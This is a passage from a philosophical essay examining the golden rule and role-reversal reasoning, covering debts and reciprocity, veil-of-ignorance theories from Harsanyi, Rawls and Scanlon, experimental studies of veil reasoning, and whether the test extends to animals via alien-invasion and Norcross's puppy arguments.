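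Parents often have to act against their children's wishes, and a child sent to bed at eight can fairly point out that his mother wouldn't like being sent to bed. In the case of the toddler and the electrical outlets, Gensler's answer was that we can be willing now for our own parents to have stopped us. That answer also applies to bedtime, but not to everything parents do. A mother who reads her daughter's diary may remember her own mother doing the same, and still object to it thirty years later.

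Being a parent also can't be the whole reason for overriding somebody, because the reason has to be general. If a mother may overrule her son because he can't judge danger, he may one day have to take away her car keys because she no longer notices red lights, even though she will probably dislike it as much as he disliked being overruled. To accept the principle in one case and reject it in the other, she needs a relevant difference between them. If she can still decide sensibly about everything except driving, that is a good reason for him not to take over her bank account as well.

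### A debt that only the creditor can cancel

Tapper describes a debtor who wouldn't mind losing $100 himself and concludes that he needn't repay the $100 he owes you. The debtor may change his mind once he imagines needing the money. But Tapper's more basic complaint is that the debtor's wishes are "quite irrelevant" to what he owes. Only a creditor can waive a debt, and Tapper thinks that someone who relies on the golden rule will let debtors waive debts too. He adds that the same problem arises with every kind of obligation.

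Only the creditor can release the debtor from the debt, but the debtor can include that difference in the reversal. He plans to keep money from a creditor who has not released him, so he has to imagine being a creditor who has released nobody and doesn't get paid. If he replies, "I'd let you off," he is imagining using his right to the money, when the question is whether he accepts other people ignoring it. To find out, he could imagine that his roof has started to leak and he has asked for his $100 back, but the borrower keeps it, claiming he is too generous to mind.

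Parfit offers a similar argument on Kant's behalf. If a robber is much poorer than you, you might be willing to give him what he steals. But you still couldn't rationally consent to his taking it by force, because you would be consenting to his doing something to you without your consent.

Most easygoing people would therefore fail the test if they kept the money. A few might pass, such as a hermit who thinks nobody ever owes him anything, even people he hasn't released from a debt. He still owes the $100, but he could keep it with a clear conscience if he thought passing the test made that permissible.

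### The neighbour who takes and never gives

Tapper's other objection about justice concerns two neighbours called Flanders and Simpson. Flanders follows the golden rule and helps Simpson whenever he can. Simpson takes all the help and gives nothing back. Tapper thinks common sense allows Flanders to keep his distance and offer his help to people who appreciate it. But the golden rule doesn't depend on how the other person behaves, so Tapper thinks it requires Flanders to keep helping Simpson. If Simpson were really nasty, following the rule could even mean helping him to do evil.

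If Flanders's defenders reply that he may stop helping Simpson, Tapper answers that they need a second rule, based on justice, for deciding who deserves help. Otherwise they must limit the golden rule to people who both follow it, which reduces it to an endorsement of mutual kindness. Gensler's point about refusing unreasonable requests doesn't satisfy Tapper, because Simpson's requests may be reasonable and the complaint is that Simpson never returns the favour.

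Tapper's objection succeeds if Flanders has to do whatever he would want in Simpson's place, because he would then want to keep borrowing the ladder. If the test is instead whether he would consent to a refusal in Simpson's place, Flanders can refuse for the same reason that Ana can refuse to lend Tom more money. Most people who had borrowed a neighbour's ladder nine times and never helped him wouldn't object if he refused. Flanders may also lend the ladder if he likes Simpson or wants to avoid trouble.

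Flanders is refusing because Simpson gave nothing back, but his reasoning differs from reciprocity as exchange in two ways. First, he still has to help in an emergency. If Simpson collapses on his lawn with chest pains, Flanders has to call an ambulance, because in Simpson's place he would object if a neighbour left him lying there, however many ladders he had borrowed. Second, it matters why Simpson gave nothing back. If Simpson has never returned a favour because he is blind and can hardly leave the house, Flanders has to keep helping, because in that position he would resent a neighbour who stopped. A strict exchange rule treats people who can't help the same as people who won't. Tapper himself relies on this distinction when he says that we owe less to people who won't reciprocate "when they can".

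When a nasty neighbour wants help to do evil, Flanders should think about the other people involved. If Simpson wants the ladder to get into Mr Doyle's bedroom, Flanders has to consider how he would feel if someone lent a burglar a ladder to get into his own. Simpson himself fails the test if he would resent a neighbour who took his help for years and never gave any. The test therefore doesn't favour exploiters, though it can't make them apply it. Tapper is right that Flanders can't count on Simpson to follow the rule.

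### Whately's charge

Helen, the teacher and Flanders all reached sensible answers by asking whether they would have a fair complaint. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century Archbishop of Dublin, would have said that they had used their knowledge of justice and given the credit to the golden rule. He denied that the rule was meant to give people their first notions of justice. "On the contrary, it presupposes that knowledge," he wrote, in a passage that Tapper quotes with approval. We can set the charge out as a dilemma:

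1. If "accept" means "want", Helen must free Leon, the teacher must pass the student, and Flanders must go on lending his ladder. These answers are wrong.
2. To avoid them, each has to ask what he or she could fairly complain about in the other position.
3. To answer that, they have to know what burglars, students and neighbours are owed.
4. Once they know it, they can act on it without imagining themselves in anybody's place.

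So the test gives wrong answers when taken literally, and once we have corrected it we don't need it.

The fourth step is the weakest, because people who know what others are owed don't always act on it. Suppose that in the morning Helen sentences a young man from her old school for a burglary much like Leon's. She suspends his sentence because prison would ruin his career. In the afternoon she gives Leon two years, though he has a career too, as a roofer. She knows that similar crimes call for similar sentences. But she may not notice that she has treated the two men differently until she imagines being in Leon's place, having watched the other man walk free that morning.

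Marcus Singer admitted that the golden rule doesn't fully determine which standards to use, but defended it by saying "it is not necessary that it do everything". Tapper answers that people who don't already see that the same standards apply to everyone lack an understanding of justice, and that teaching them the golden rule won't supply it. Tapper may be right about such people, but people who understand justice can also treat others unfairly. The students who bargained over the Texas motorcycle accident presumably knew what fairness was. Their idea of a fair settlement still depended on which side they were on, so explaining justice to them wouldn't have addressed the problem.

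The third step is also too strong, because people can object to something without having a standard that condemns it. Parfit's slave-owner lived among people who thought slavery was just. If he had started from their standards, he would have concluded that slaves were owed very little. When he imagines becoming a slave, he objects anyway, and his objection gives him a reason to doubt his beliefs about justice. He does need some sense of what it is to be wronged, so Whately was right that a person with no notion of justice couldn't use the test. But almost everyone has that sense, except the rare egoist who resents nothing.

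A sense of being wronged can be mistaken too. Many drunk drivers are outraged when they lose their licences, and a judge who has driven drunk may find that she would also be outraged. To decide whether to change her sentences or her reaction, she would have to look at how many people drunk drivers kill and whether losing a licence keeps them off the road.

Pogge draws the limit in a similar place. He doubts that any wording of the golden rule works as a strict criterion of right and wrong, but keeps the idea that we need a single standard for how far people may put their own interests first. If Flanders thinks he may spend his Saturdays fishing while Simpson struggles with a fence, he must let Simpson go fishing when Flanders's own fence is broken. Neither can work out from this how many Saturdays a good neighbour should give up.

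Tapper suggests that the golden rule might be easier to defend if we made it subordinate to ordinary morality. It would then tell us to do for others the just and kind acts that we would want them to do for us, and we would rely on ordinary morality to decide which acts are just. This would help Helen, whose standard was sound and whose only mistake was failing to apply it to Leon. It would help the slave-owner less, because he would rely on the morality of his neighbours, who all thought slavery was just.

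## When more than two parties are affected

Six neighbours share a courtyard and are thinking of installing a bottle bank. The only place for it is under Grace's bedroom window. The other five would no longer have to drive their empties to the supermarket. Suppose we can measure how well people's lives go in units, and that all six now have 20. If the bottle bank were installed, Grace would lose 10 units and each of the others would gain 3.

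Ravi, one of the five, applies the role-reversal test to the plan. In Grace's place he would object to losing so much sleep to save other people a short drive, so the plan fails. But if Grace imagines being Ravi, she may object to going without the bottle bank for the sake of one neighbour, and she can imagine the same complaint from the other four. By swapping places, each of them can learn what one other person would object to, but not how to weigh one objection against another, or whether five small objections add up to a large one.

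Giving everyone a veto doesn't help, because somebody may object to every option. In Parfit's example, an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger, Black, in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You might refuse to lose your leg, and Black would refuse to die, but the rescuers must do something. Parfit suggests asking what each of you could *rationally* consent to. You could rationally let them save Black, since you could regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black, who is young and can expect a good life, could not rationally consent to die for your leg, so the rescuers should save her.

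This works well when one person stands to lose much more than the other, but it is less helpful in the courtyard. Parfit thinks we often have enough reason to choose what is impartially best even when it is bad for us. So Grace could perhaps rationally consent to the bottle bank if it is impartially best, but the neighbours disagree about whether it is.

### Kohlberg's musical chairs

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, best known for his theory of how moral reasoning develops in children, extended role reversal to any number of people. He called the procedure "moral musical chairs":

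1. Sit in each person's seat in turn, including your own, and consider what that person could claim.
2. Ask whether the person making each claim could still uphold it without knowing which seat was his.
3. Drop the claims that fail, and act on those that survive.

Kohlberg applied role reversal to the story of Heinz, whose wife is dying. A druggist has a drug that might save her, but charges more than Heinz can raise, and Heinz considers stealing it. The druggist claims a right to his property, but he can't uphold that claim once he imagines being the wife, because he wouldn't put someone else's property above his own life. The wife can still uphold her claim to the drug when she imagines being the druggist, so Kohlberg concludes that her claim should prevail.

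In the courtyard, Ravi's claim to 3 units fails when he imagines himself in Grace's place, and so do the claims of the other four neighbours, taken one at a time. Grace's claim survives when she imagines herself in any of their places, if she thinks it is worth giving up 3 units to spare somebody a loss of 10. But the five neighbours could jointly claim the 15 units they stand to gain. Someone who didn't know which of the six people he was would have five chances in six of benefiting if that claim were granted. Kohlberg's three steps include no rule on whether people may combine their claims in this way, and Grace's claim prevails only if they may not.

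### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi turned not knowing your seat into a calculation. In papers from 1953 and 1955, he imagined an observer who must choose between social arrangements while believing that he is equally likely to be any of the people in them. He would have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, as in the same-situation form of the test. If there are n people, and U₁ is how well the first person's life goes, U₂ the second's and so on, the observer's expected utility is

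- (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This is the average. Without the bottle bank, the average is 20. With it, the observer has one chance in six of having 10 units and five chances in six of having 23, so the average is (10 + 5 × 23) / 6, or about 20.8. He therefore chooses the bottle bank. As long as the number of people stays the same, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total, so Harsanyi arrives at utilitarianism, as Hare did from the meaning of "ought".

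The calculation requires the observer to compare Grace's units with Ravi's. It also assumes that the observer cares only about the average result of the gamble. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* keeps Harsanyi's framework but allows the observer to be more cautious. Her view, which she calls relative prioritarianism, counts everyone's well-being but gives more weight to that of the relatively worse off.

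The observer is certain of 10 units and has a five-in-six chance of 13 more. Harsanyi's observer multiplies the 13 by 5/6. A more cautious observer multiplies it by a smaller number. If he squares the probability, for example, he gets 10 + 13 × 25/36, or about 19.0. That is less than 20, so he rejects the bottle bank. Neither observer knows who he will be or favours anyone, but they reach opposite verdicts because one is more willing to gamble.

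### Rawls's veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, race, sex, talents and even their idea of a good life. Some philosophers would have it hide their species too. The people choosing want to do well for themselves, but can't favour themselves because they don't know who they are. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) explains that the people in Buchak's version consider their prospects of being in any social position, while those in Rawls's ask how they would fare in the worst one.

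Rawls denied that people behind his veil could assume an equal chance of being anyone, since they know nothing on which to base the odds. He thought they would play safe and pick the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best, a strategy known as maximin. They would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then accept social and economic inequalities only if positions were open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities were "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in *Cultural theory and political philosophy*).

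The worst position in the courtyard has 20 units without the bottle bank and 10 with it, so the plan fails a worst-off rule. This result depends on everyone starting with the same amount. If Grace started with 40 units and everyone else with 20, the bottle bank would leave her with 30 and the others with 23. The worst position would improve from 20 to 23, so the plan would pass the same rule, though Grace would still lose 10 units.

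Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that nobody sensible makes decisions this way. Someone following maximin would take a dull job at home over a much better one in a distant city, because the plane there might crash. He also complained that Rawls's theory would make us discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is well off, healthy or talented. If everyone started equal, maximin would rule out the bottle bank even if Grace lost only a tenth of a unit and each of the others gained a thousand.

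Rawls answered that he meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, where people can't estimate the odds and a bad choice might leave them with an intolerable life, such as slavery. That is a good reason for caution about constitutions, but it doesn't show that reversal itself favours the worst off. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's principles to pessimism and aversion to risk and unknown odds. If that is right, Rawls and Harsanyi differ in their attitude to taking chances, much as Buchak and Harsanyi do.

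### Scanlon's comparison of objections

T. M. Scanlon does without the gamble. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he argues that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that others couldn't reasonably reject. To find out whether people could reasonably reject a principle, we consider what it would mean for individuals in each position, and compare their objections one at a time. Put roughly as a procedure:

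1. For each option, find the person with the strongest objection to it.
2. Compare those objections with each other, without adding anyone else's.
3. Choose the option whose strongest objection is the weakest.

Grace objects to losing 10 units, and nobody on the other side has more than 3 at stake, so the neighbours should reject the bottle bank, even if fifty people wanted it. In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

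Most people agree about Jones, but the procedure becomes hard to accept when the objections are nearly equal. Applied strictly, it would spare one person a loss of 10 units by imposing a loss of 9 on each of a million others. Scanlon does let numbers break ties. He argues that if we could save either one stranger or two and ignored the numbers, the second of the two could complain that we were treating her life as making no difference.

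Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, also looks for a justification we could offer to each person. He holds that it matters morally whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been, and that both Rawls and the utilitarians are insensitive to this. For example, if Grace starts with 40 units and loses 10, the worst-off rule doesn't count her loss, because it compares only the lowest positions before and after.

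The table applies the rules to the courtyard. In the last column, each of the five gives Grace something worth 2.2 units, perhaps towards better windows and a holiday, which leaves her with 21 units and each of them with 20.8.

| Rule | Everyone starts at 20 | Grace starts at 40, the others at 20 | Everyone starts at 20 and the five compensate Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Accept: 20 rises to 20.8 | Accept: 23.3 rises to 24.2 | Accept: 20 rises to 20.8 |
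| Best worst position | Reject: 20 falls to 10 | Accept: 20 rises to 23 | Accept: 20 rises to 20.8 |
| Weakest strongest objection | Reject: 10 against 3 | Reject: 10 against 3 | Accept: nobody loses |

(The middle verdict in the bottom row counts only the size of each loss. Scanlon allows that being badly off can strengthen a person's objection, which might change it.)

### Why reversal doesn't choose between them

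The neighbours could all imagine every position accurately and impartially and still disagree about the bottle bank. They would need a further principle about whether to add benefits together and how much extra weight to give the worse off. Anyone who gives each unit of Grace's loss more than 1.5 times the weight of a unit of gain to the others will reject the plan, because her loss of 10 units will then outweigh their combined gain of 15. The idea of changing places gives no reason to choose a weight above 1.5 rather than below it.

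Hooker reaches a similar conclusion in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*. He had once argued that giving priority to the worse off was a kind of partiality towards them, and so no better than giving priority to an elite. He now withdraws that complaint and accepts that "no appeal to impartiality by itself can resolve the question" of which considerations are fundamental. He also imagines somebody who isn't a songwriter and has no special connection to any, but who assesses moral rules by how well they serve the best songwriters. This person isn't favouring himself or his friends, but his rules are still unacceptable, so we need some reason besides bias to reject them.

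Parfit hoped that the rival theories would agree on general rules. According to Hooker, Parfit argued that the only principles everyone could rationally will everyone to accept are those that would make things go best. Such agreement is more plausible for a rule covering many decisions than for a single decision about a bottle bank. If the neighbours decide about a bike shed next year and a boiler the year after, and different people lose each time, a policy of choosing the largest total gain may leave all six better off. But Grace could still lose every time because she lives on the ground floor, and then the theories would conflict again.

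### The objection that people lead separate lives

Grace might sensibly give up 10 units this year to gain 15 next year, but if the 15 go to other people, nothing makes up for her loss. Helen, the judge, had the same problem when she imagined living both Leon's life and Mr Doyle's. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it extends reasoning that makes sense within one life to a whole society. Harsanyi's observer seems to make this mistake when he treats six people's fortunes as six possible outcomes for himself.

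The philosopher John Cottingham, whom Hooker quotes, makes a related complaint that human lives don't get their value from contributing to "some giant amalgam" called the good. Hooker replies that this gets the utilitarian view backwards, because the total consists of how well individual lives go and so gets its value from them. This answers Cottingham's complaint, but it doesn't answer Grace, who agrees that her life counts and wants to know why she should lose out for other people's convenience.

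Utilitarians have a better reply to her. If the neighbours turn the plan down, five separate people each go without 3 units so that she can keep 10, and nobody repays them either. Every rule in the table lets some people do worse than they could have done for the sake of others, so the fact that lives are separate can't by itself show that we should never add up benefits. Still, that fact gives the neighbours a strong reason to compensate Grace if they can, and once they do, the plan passes all three rules.

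The objection damages Harsanyi's argument more than his conclusion. Suppose that the bottle bank could go under any of the six windows, and that the neighbours agreed to draw lots. Each would have a five-in-six chance of gaining 3 and a one-in-six chance of losing 10, which is worth taking on average. The loser would have little to complain about, because she took a real risk for a real chance to gain. But Grace never had any chance of being Ravi, and the fact that she *would* have accepted the gamble doesn't justify making her bear the loss. A utilitarian would do better to argue directly for adding up the neighbours' gains and losses.

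### What people choose behind a veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested how reasoning of Harsanyi's kind affects moral judgements. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 people and preregistered four of them. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be anyone the decision affected, and said what they would selfishly want. They then gave a moral judgement about the ordinary version of the case. In the simplest comparisons, other participants gave only the moral judgement.

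One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a man into its path. Behind the veil, where you could be any of the six people, you have a five-in-six chance of living if somebody pushes him and a one-in-six chance if nobody does. People who had thought about those odds were later more likely to approve of pushing. The effect also appeared in a case described by The Ladders, in which a hospital could take one patient off oxygen to save nine. It appeared again in a real donation decision, covered in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), in which $200 could cure two people in India or one in the United States.

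To check whether the exercise worked just by making people think about numbers, the researchers gave 735 people a case in which a driverless car must kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. Some imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, as if they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. Others imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups had to consider probabilities and other people's positions, but the one-in-ten group was afterwards more likely to approve of sacrificing the passenger.

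In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take these findings as further support for consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right. But the cases barely test its rivals. In the footbridge dilemma somebody dies whatever you do, so the worst position is equally bad either way. Your odds behind the veil differ only because the options save different numbers of people. Rawls's maximin rule therefore favors neither option, and a participant who preferred that rule couldn't have shown it by choosing one.

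*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) summarizes Martin and Kusev's objection that the driverless car experiment encouraged selfishness, because participants had a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian. Harsanyi's observer would face the same odds, so using them is consistent with his procedure, but it means that people's answers behind the veil are little evidence of their concern for others. When Martin and Kusev's team used even odds, support for saving the greater number still rose.

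The best evidence that a veil reduces bias comes from *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up conducted during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants judged whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 with the ventilator. In the first study, with 414 people, 53 per cent approved without the veil exercise and 66 per cent after it. In the second, with 1,256 people, approval rose from 53 to 61 per cent.

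In the second study, most of the change came from older participants:

| Age | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Only 37 people over 60 who did the exercise passed the comprehension checks, so the 62 per cent in the bottom row is a rough figure. Including everyone who failed a check lowers it to 55 per cent, which is still a large rise. The exercise seems to have led older people to adopt the view that most of the young already held. The result doesn't show that they became utilitarians, because the other rules also favour the younger patient. Dying at 25 is a worse fate than dying at 65, and 55 years is a bigger loss than 15.

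Experiments that make people choose between helping the worst off and maximising the total give mixed results. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, had people play a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, with some players in much better positions than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-placed players or harvest as many trees as possible overall. In four of the five studies, those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst off. They were also more likely to stick to that choice. In the second study, 66 per cent kept it after moving to a position where it would put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start.

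The effect wasn't significant in the fifth study, which used the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing the two principles. The original wording, which mentioned "the players who are most disadvantaged", may therefore have mattered. But the fifth study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a smaller effect. An experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) goes against Rawls's view. Behind the veil, people preferred inequality that favoured those at the top. Once they learned their positions, those at the bottom wanted more equality.

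Bruno and colleagues offered 239 Italians a choice between the rules in another driverless car case, with one passenger and three pedestrians. One option gave three of the four people a 99 per cent chance of survival and the fourth 1 per cent, an average of 74.5 per cent. Another gave them 42, 38, 38 and 90 per cent, which lowered the average to 52 per cent but raised the lowest chance from 1 to 38 per cent. Few people chose a third option, which saved the passenger and one pedestrian. When participants saw only the percentages, 64 per cent chose the option with the highest average and 33 per cent chose the one with the highest minimum. When they saw which chance belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian, but not who they would be, the split narrowed to 52 and 42 per cent.

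They then learned their own roles. Twenty-eight per cent of passengers and 72 per cent of pedestrians chose the option with the highest average, which left the passenger with the 1 per cent chance.

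## Whether animals can take the other role

Grace could tell her neighbours what she thought of the bottle bank, and each of them could imagine living where she did. Nora breeds pigs for meat, and they can't tell her what they think of how she treats them. She cuts off the piglets' tails without anaesthetic, keeps the sows in crates too narrow to turn round in, and sends the young pigs to slaughter at six months. She would be outraged if anyone treated her like this. Is she therefore wronging the pigs, or does the role-reversal test apply only between people?

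### The argument from stronger aliens

People who think the test does apply often ask us to imagine an invasion:

1. If aliens much stronger and cleverer than us bred, caged and killed us because they liked the taste, we would object, and would think that they were wronging us.
2. These aliens would stand to us as we stand to pigs. They would have the power to do it, and plenty of other things to eat.
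3. If it is wrong for them, it is wrong for anyone to do the same to weaker creatures, unless there is a morally relevant difference between the cases.
4. No difference between people and pigs is enough to justify it.
5. So it is wrong for us to do this to pigs.

Southan calls this a "sci-fi update to the Golden Rule" in *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights*. The idea behind it is ancient. In his 47th letter, on slaves, the Roman philosopher Seneca told a friend to treat those below him as he would want those above him to treat him. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the same rule for a world with superhuman machines, and the novelist Vernor Vinge repeated it in a 1993 essay about such machines.

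Almost everyone accepts the first premise, the second only describes the story, and the third is universalizability. That leaves the fourth, and the difference people usually mention first is intelligence. In Huemer's *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, a meat-eating student says that animals' pain hardly matters because animals aren't intelligent. His friend asks whether it would have been acceptable for Einstein to torture the rest of us for a small benefit. The student says no, because Einstein wasn't smarter than us by enough. When the friend asks about superintelligent aliens, the student decides that there must be a threshold of intelligence, and that nobody may torture a creature above it. He can't say where the threshold is, except that it is higher than cows, chickens, pigs and any other animal he likes to eat.

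It is hard to explain why pain should start to matter at a certain level of intelligence. A threshold isn't absurd in itself, but we can explain what the one for voting is for. Huemer's vegetarian imagines two people with equally bad headaches and only one pill, and nobody thinks the pill should go to the one who is better at differential equations.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who debated Huemer on the blog EconLog, does think that the suffering of intelligent beings matters much more than that of less intelligent ones. He trusts our reactions to particular cases over general principles about suffering, and he doubts that anyone must give up building a swimming pool to spare a den of mice. A reader objected that the aliens might be a trillion times cleverer than us, so without a threshold they would be justified in torturing us for mild amusement. Another reader recalled that Caplan had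 already agreed that a creature could, in theory, be intelligent enough to be justified in torturing us to avoid a stubbed toe. His position is consistent, but this case is as easy for him to accept as the speeding stranger in an identical green car was for Owen.

Southan thinks the alien argument also counts against the way vegans treat animals. If the aliens were vegans and treated us as vegans treat animals, they could still eat our crops and leave us to starve, knock down our towns to build their own, poison us when we came back for food, and sterilise the few they kept as pets. We would object to all of it. He concludes that humans can't consistently apply the golden rule to other animals, and that any sacrifice short of our own extinction is a token one.

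He is right that giving up meat isn't enough if passing the test means doing only what animals would want. But the test works better when it asks what we would object to, and we would object to some of these things more than others. If the aliens had nowhere else to live, we would fight them for the land but might admit that we would have done the same in their place. We would not sympathize in that way with aliens who had plenty to eat and bred us in cages because they liked how we tasted. It wouldn't help their case to say that they were already taking some of our land and might as well farm us too.

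### Whether the other party must be able to reciprocate

A more promising difference is that people can follow moral rules and pigs can't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, some theories give animals a lesser moral status because animals can't respect others' rights in return.

Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, a blog post from a group that defends animal experiments, uses this to answer the alien argument. It argues that if the aliens have no morality, asking what they ought to do makes no more sense than asking it of a hungry lion. If they do have morality, they will see that we also understand rules such as the golden rule, and they will leave us alone as fellow moral agents. Mice don't understand such rules, so aliens who experimented on mice but spared us would be consistent. The philosopher Robert C. Jones replied in the comments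 that moral agency comes in degrees, as it does in children and teenagers, so the aliens might have far more of it than we do. The blogger answered that either you can agree on rules and keep them or you can't.

Even if he is right about that, we can apply the test to the condition itself. Suppose the aliens can read each other's minds and make agreements only with creatures that can't hide their intentions. We can never give them the assurance they give one another. By their standard we are no more able to reciprocate than a pig is by ours, and we would still object to the cages. So our objection doesn't seem to rest on our ability to reciprocate.

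The post also quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that if aliens did attack, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Loyalty to our own species may explain why we would fight, but if that loyalty is enough to justify Nora, the aliens' loyalty to their own side is enough to justify them.

Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, defends the condition more carefully. He accepts that animals suffer, and is willing to assume that they do so consciously. But he thinks they lack rational agency, the ability to govern their behaviour by general rules and to think about what would happen if most people adopted them. Like Rawls and Scanlon, he holds that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on. These agents can't start from any moral beliefs, because the agreement is supposed to produce those. They would protect each other and rational Martians, but they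 have no reason to protect pigs. Appointing somebody to speak for the pigs would assume that pigs deserve protection, which is what we are trying to find out.

On this view, having any moral claims depends on being able to take part in an agreement. It doesn't depend on an actual exchange of benefits, so a rational agent is protected even if he never does anything for anybody.

Carruthers knows that most people would be horrified to find teenagers about to set fire to a cat. He invents a case to rule out the explanation that it would upset animal-lovers. Astrid leaves the solar system for good in a private rocket and, when she gets bored, uses her cat as a dartboard, and nobody will ever find out. He says this is wrong because it shows she is cruel, and cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other people. He thinks this link probably depends on culture. In a society where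 nobody keeps pets, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the meat might not be showing cruelty.

That is hard to believe, because the dog suffers just as much in either society. If a drug could stop cruelty to animals from spreading to people, Carruthers would seem to have no objection left to burning the cat.

### Infants and severely disabled people

Newborn babies can't agree to rules either, nor can some people with severe learning disabilities or advanced dementia. If protection depends on making agreements, they seem to have no more claim to it than pigs do.

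Carruthers answers that rational agents would want rules that people can live with. People love their children and elderly relatives as deeply as they love anything, and would violently resist if the state could use them in painful experiments. Protecting babies as their parents' property wouldn't be enough. In "Contractualism and Animals", a chapter of his 1992 book, Carruthers imagines that he is trapped in a mine and your cherished Mercedes is blocking the entrance. He may wreck the car to get out, and you would have to accept that. No parent could accept the same reasoning about a child. So the agents would give every human being full moral standing. They wouldn't do this for pets, because attachment to pets is weaker and may not be found in every culture.

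The chapter also argues that a rule protecting only rational people would invite unscrupulous people to keep narrowing it, because no sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a slow learner from someone with a severe disability. On this argument, excluding animals does not carry the same risk, because the line between humans and other animals is sharp.

These arguments may well show that a society should protect all its members, but they give an odd account of why torturing a baby is wrong, because they depend entirely on what adults feel or might do next. In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) imagines a birth defect that causes severe learning disability, green skin, and the absence of any emotional bond between parent and child. He directs the example at philosophers who protect disabled people out of sympathy, but it also counts against the argument from attachment. Nobody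 would riot over the green children, and their skin makes them easy to distinguish from everyone else, yet hurting them would surely still be wrong. The role-reversal test can explain why without appealing to the parents, since we object to the idea of someone hurting us if we were in that condition.

Others argue that disabled people belong to a rational *kind*, whatever their individual abilities. In reply, Norcross imagines a trial in the afterlife. Four of the five male defendants are guilty, and Saint Peter sends the fifth, Gandhi, to hell with them because guilt is normal for the men in this trial. If rationality is what matters, it is strange to decide how to treat an individual by how rational other members of the kind are.

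The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, whom Norcross quotes, says that when we see someone with a severe disability we think "That could be me", whereas it makes no sense to think that one might have been born a monkey. But the test needs only an attitude towards what happens in the monkey's position. It doesn't need "I might have been born a monkey" to be literally true, as we saw with Hare's claim that he might have been Napoleon.

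### Fred's puppies

Norcross's main argument relies on a hypothetical case and doesn't require anyone to imagine being an animal. Police find twenty-six small cages in Fred's basement, each holding a mutilated puppy. Fred explains that a car accident damaged the gland that let him taste chocolate. The hormone he needs forms in puppies' brains after months of severe suffering, and each puppy yields a week's supply. He says that he isn't a sadist and would gladly use another method if there were one, but that he can't face life without chocolate.

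Hardly anyone thinks this excuses Fred. Norcross then asks how people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat differ from him, since most of them could also eat something else, and goes through the likely answers.

- Fred tortures the animals himself. But he would be no better if he paid somebody else to do it.
- One shopper can't influence a huge industry. Suppose, though, that producers breed 250,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who give up chicken. Each person then has a one in 10,000 chance of tipping the balance, and 250,000 ÷ 10,000 is 25 chickens a year, about as many as Norcross assumes one person eats.
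- Fred needs the suffering, whereas on farms it is a side effect. But we could change the story so that the hormone comes from forcing drain cleaner down a puppy's throat, with the agony as a side effect, and Fred would be just as bad.
- Puppies matter more than pigs. Pigs are probably about as rational as puppies, however, and Fred couldn't defend himself by proving that he had picked stupid and disloyal ones.

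Norcross admits that the reply about the single shopper depends on invented numbers, but the reasoning holds for any threshold of that kind. People seem most reluctant to give up the claim that puppies matter more, and it looks like special pleading for animals we happen to like.

Some people in Norcross's audiences have made their views consistent in the opposite way. They are sure that factory farming is acceptable, so they conclude that torturing puppies must be acceptable too, and that their horror at it is only sentiment. Norcross calls this "the Texan's challenge". It is another case of levelling down, and an appeal to consistency can't rule it out. He can only point out that most people are much more certain that Fred's treatment of the puppies is wrong than that eating factory-farmed meat is acceptable.

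The puppies can't make or keep agreements, so anyone who thinks Fred wrongs *them* has dropped the reciprocity condition. Carruthers would say we are condemning Fred's character. But Fred takes no pleasure in the suffering. His character flaw is that the puppies' pain doesn't stop him, which is a flaw only if their pain is a reason to stop.

Norcross thinks the appeal to reciprocity confuses whether a being can have duties with whether it deserves moral protection. A dog can't have duties, so we can't blame it for stealing the roast, but it doesn't follow that we can do what we like to the dog, because moral protection doesn't depend on being able to have duties. He has also heard many students defend eating meat on the ground that the animals would eat us if they could. That is probably false of cows, and the defence replaces the golden rule with a policy of treating others well only to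 get something back. In a separate paper on Carruthers, Norcross argues that every well-known version of the social contract begs the question against animals. That seems fair, since if only rational agents write the rules, and only for their own benefit, animals are excluded from the start.

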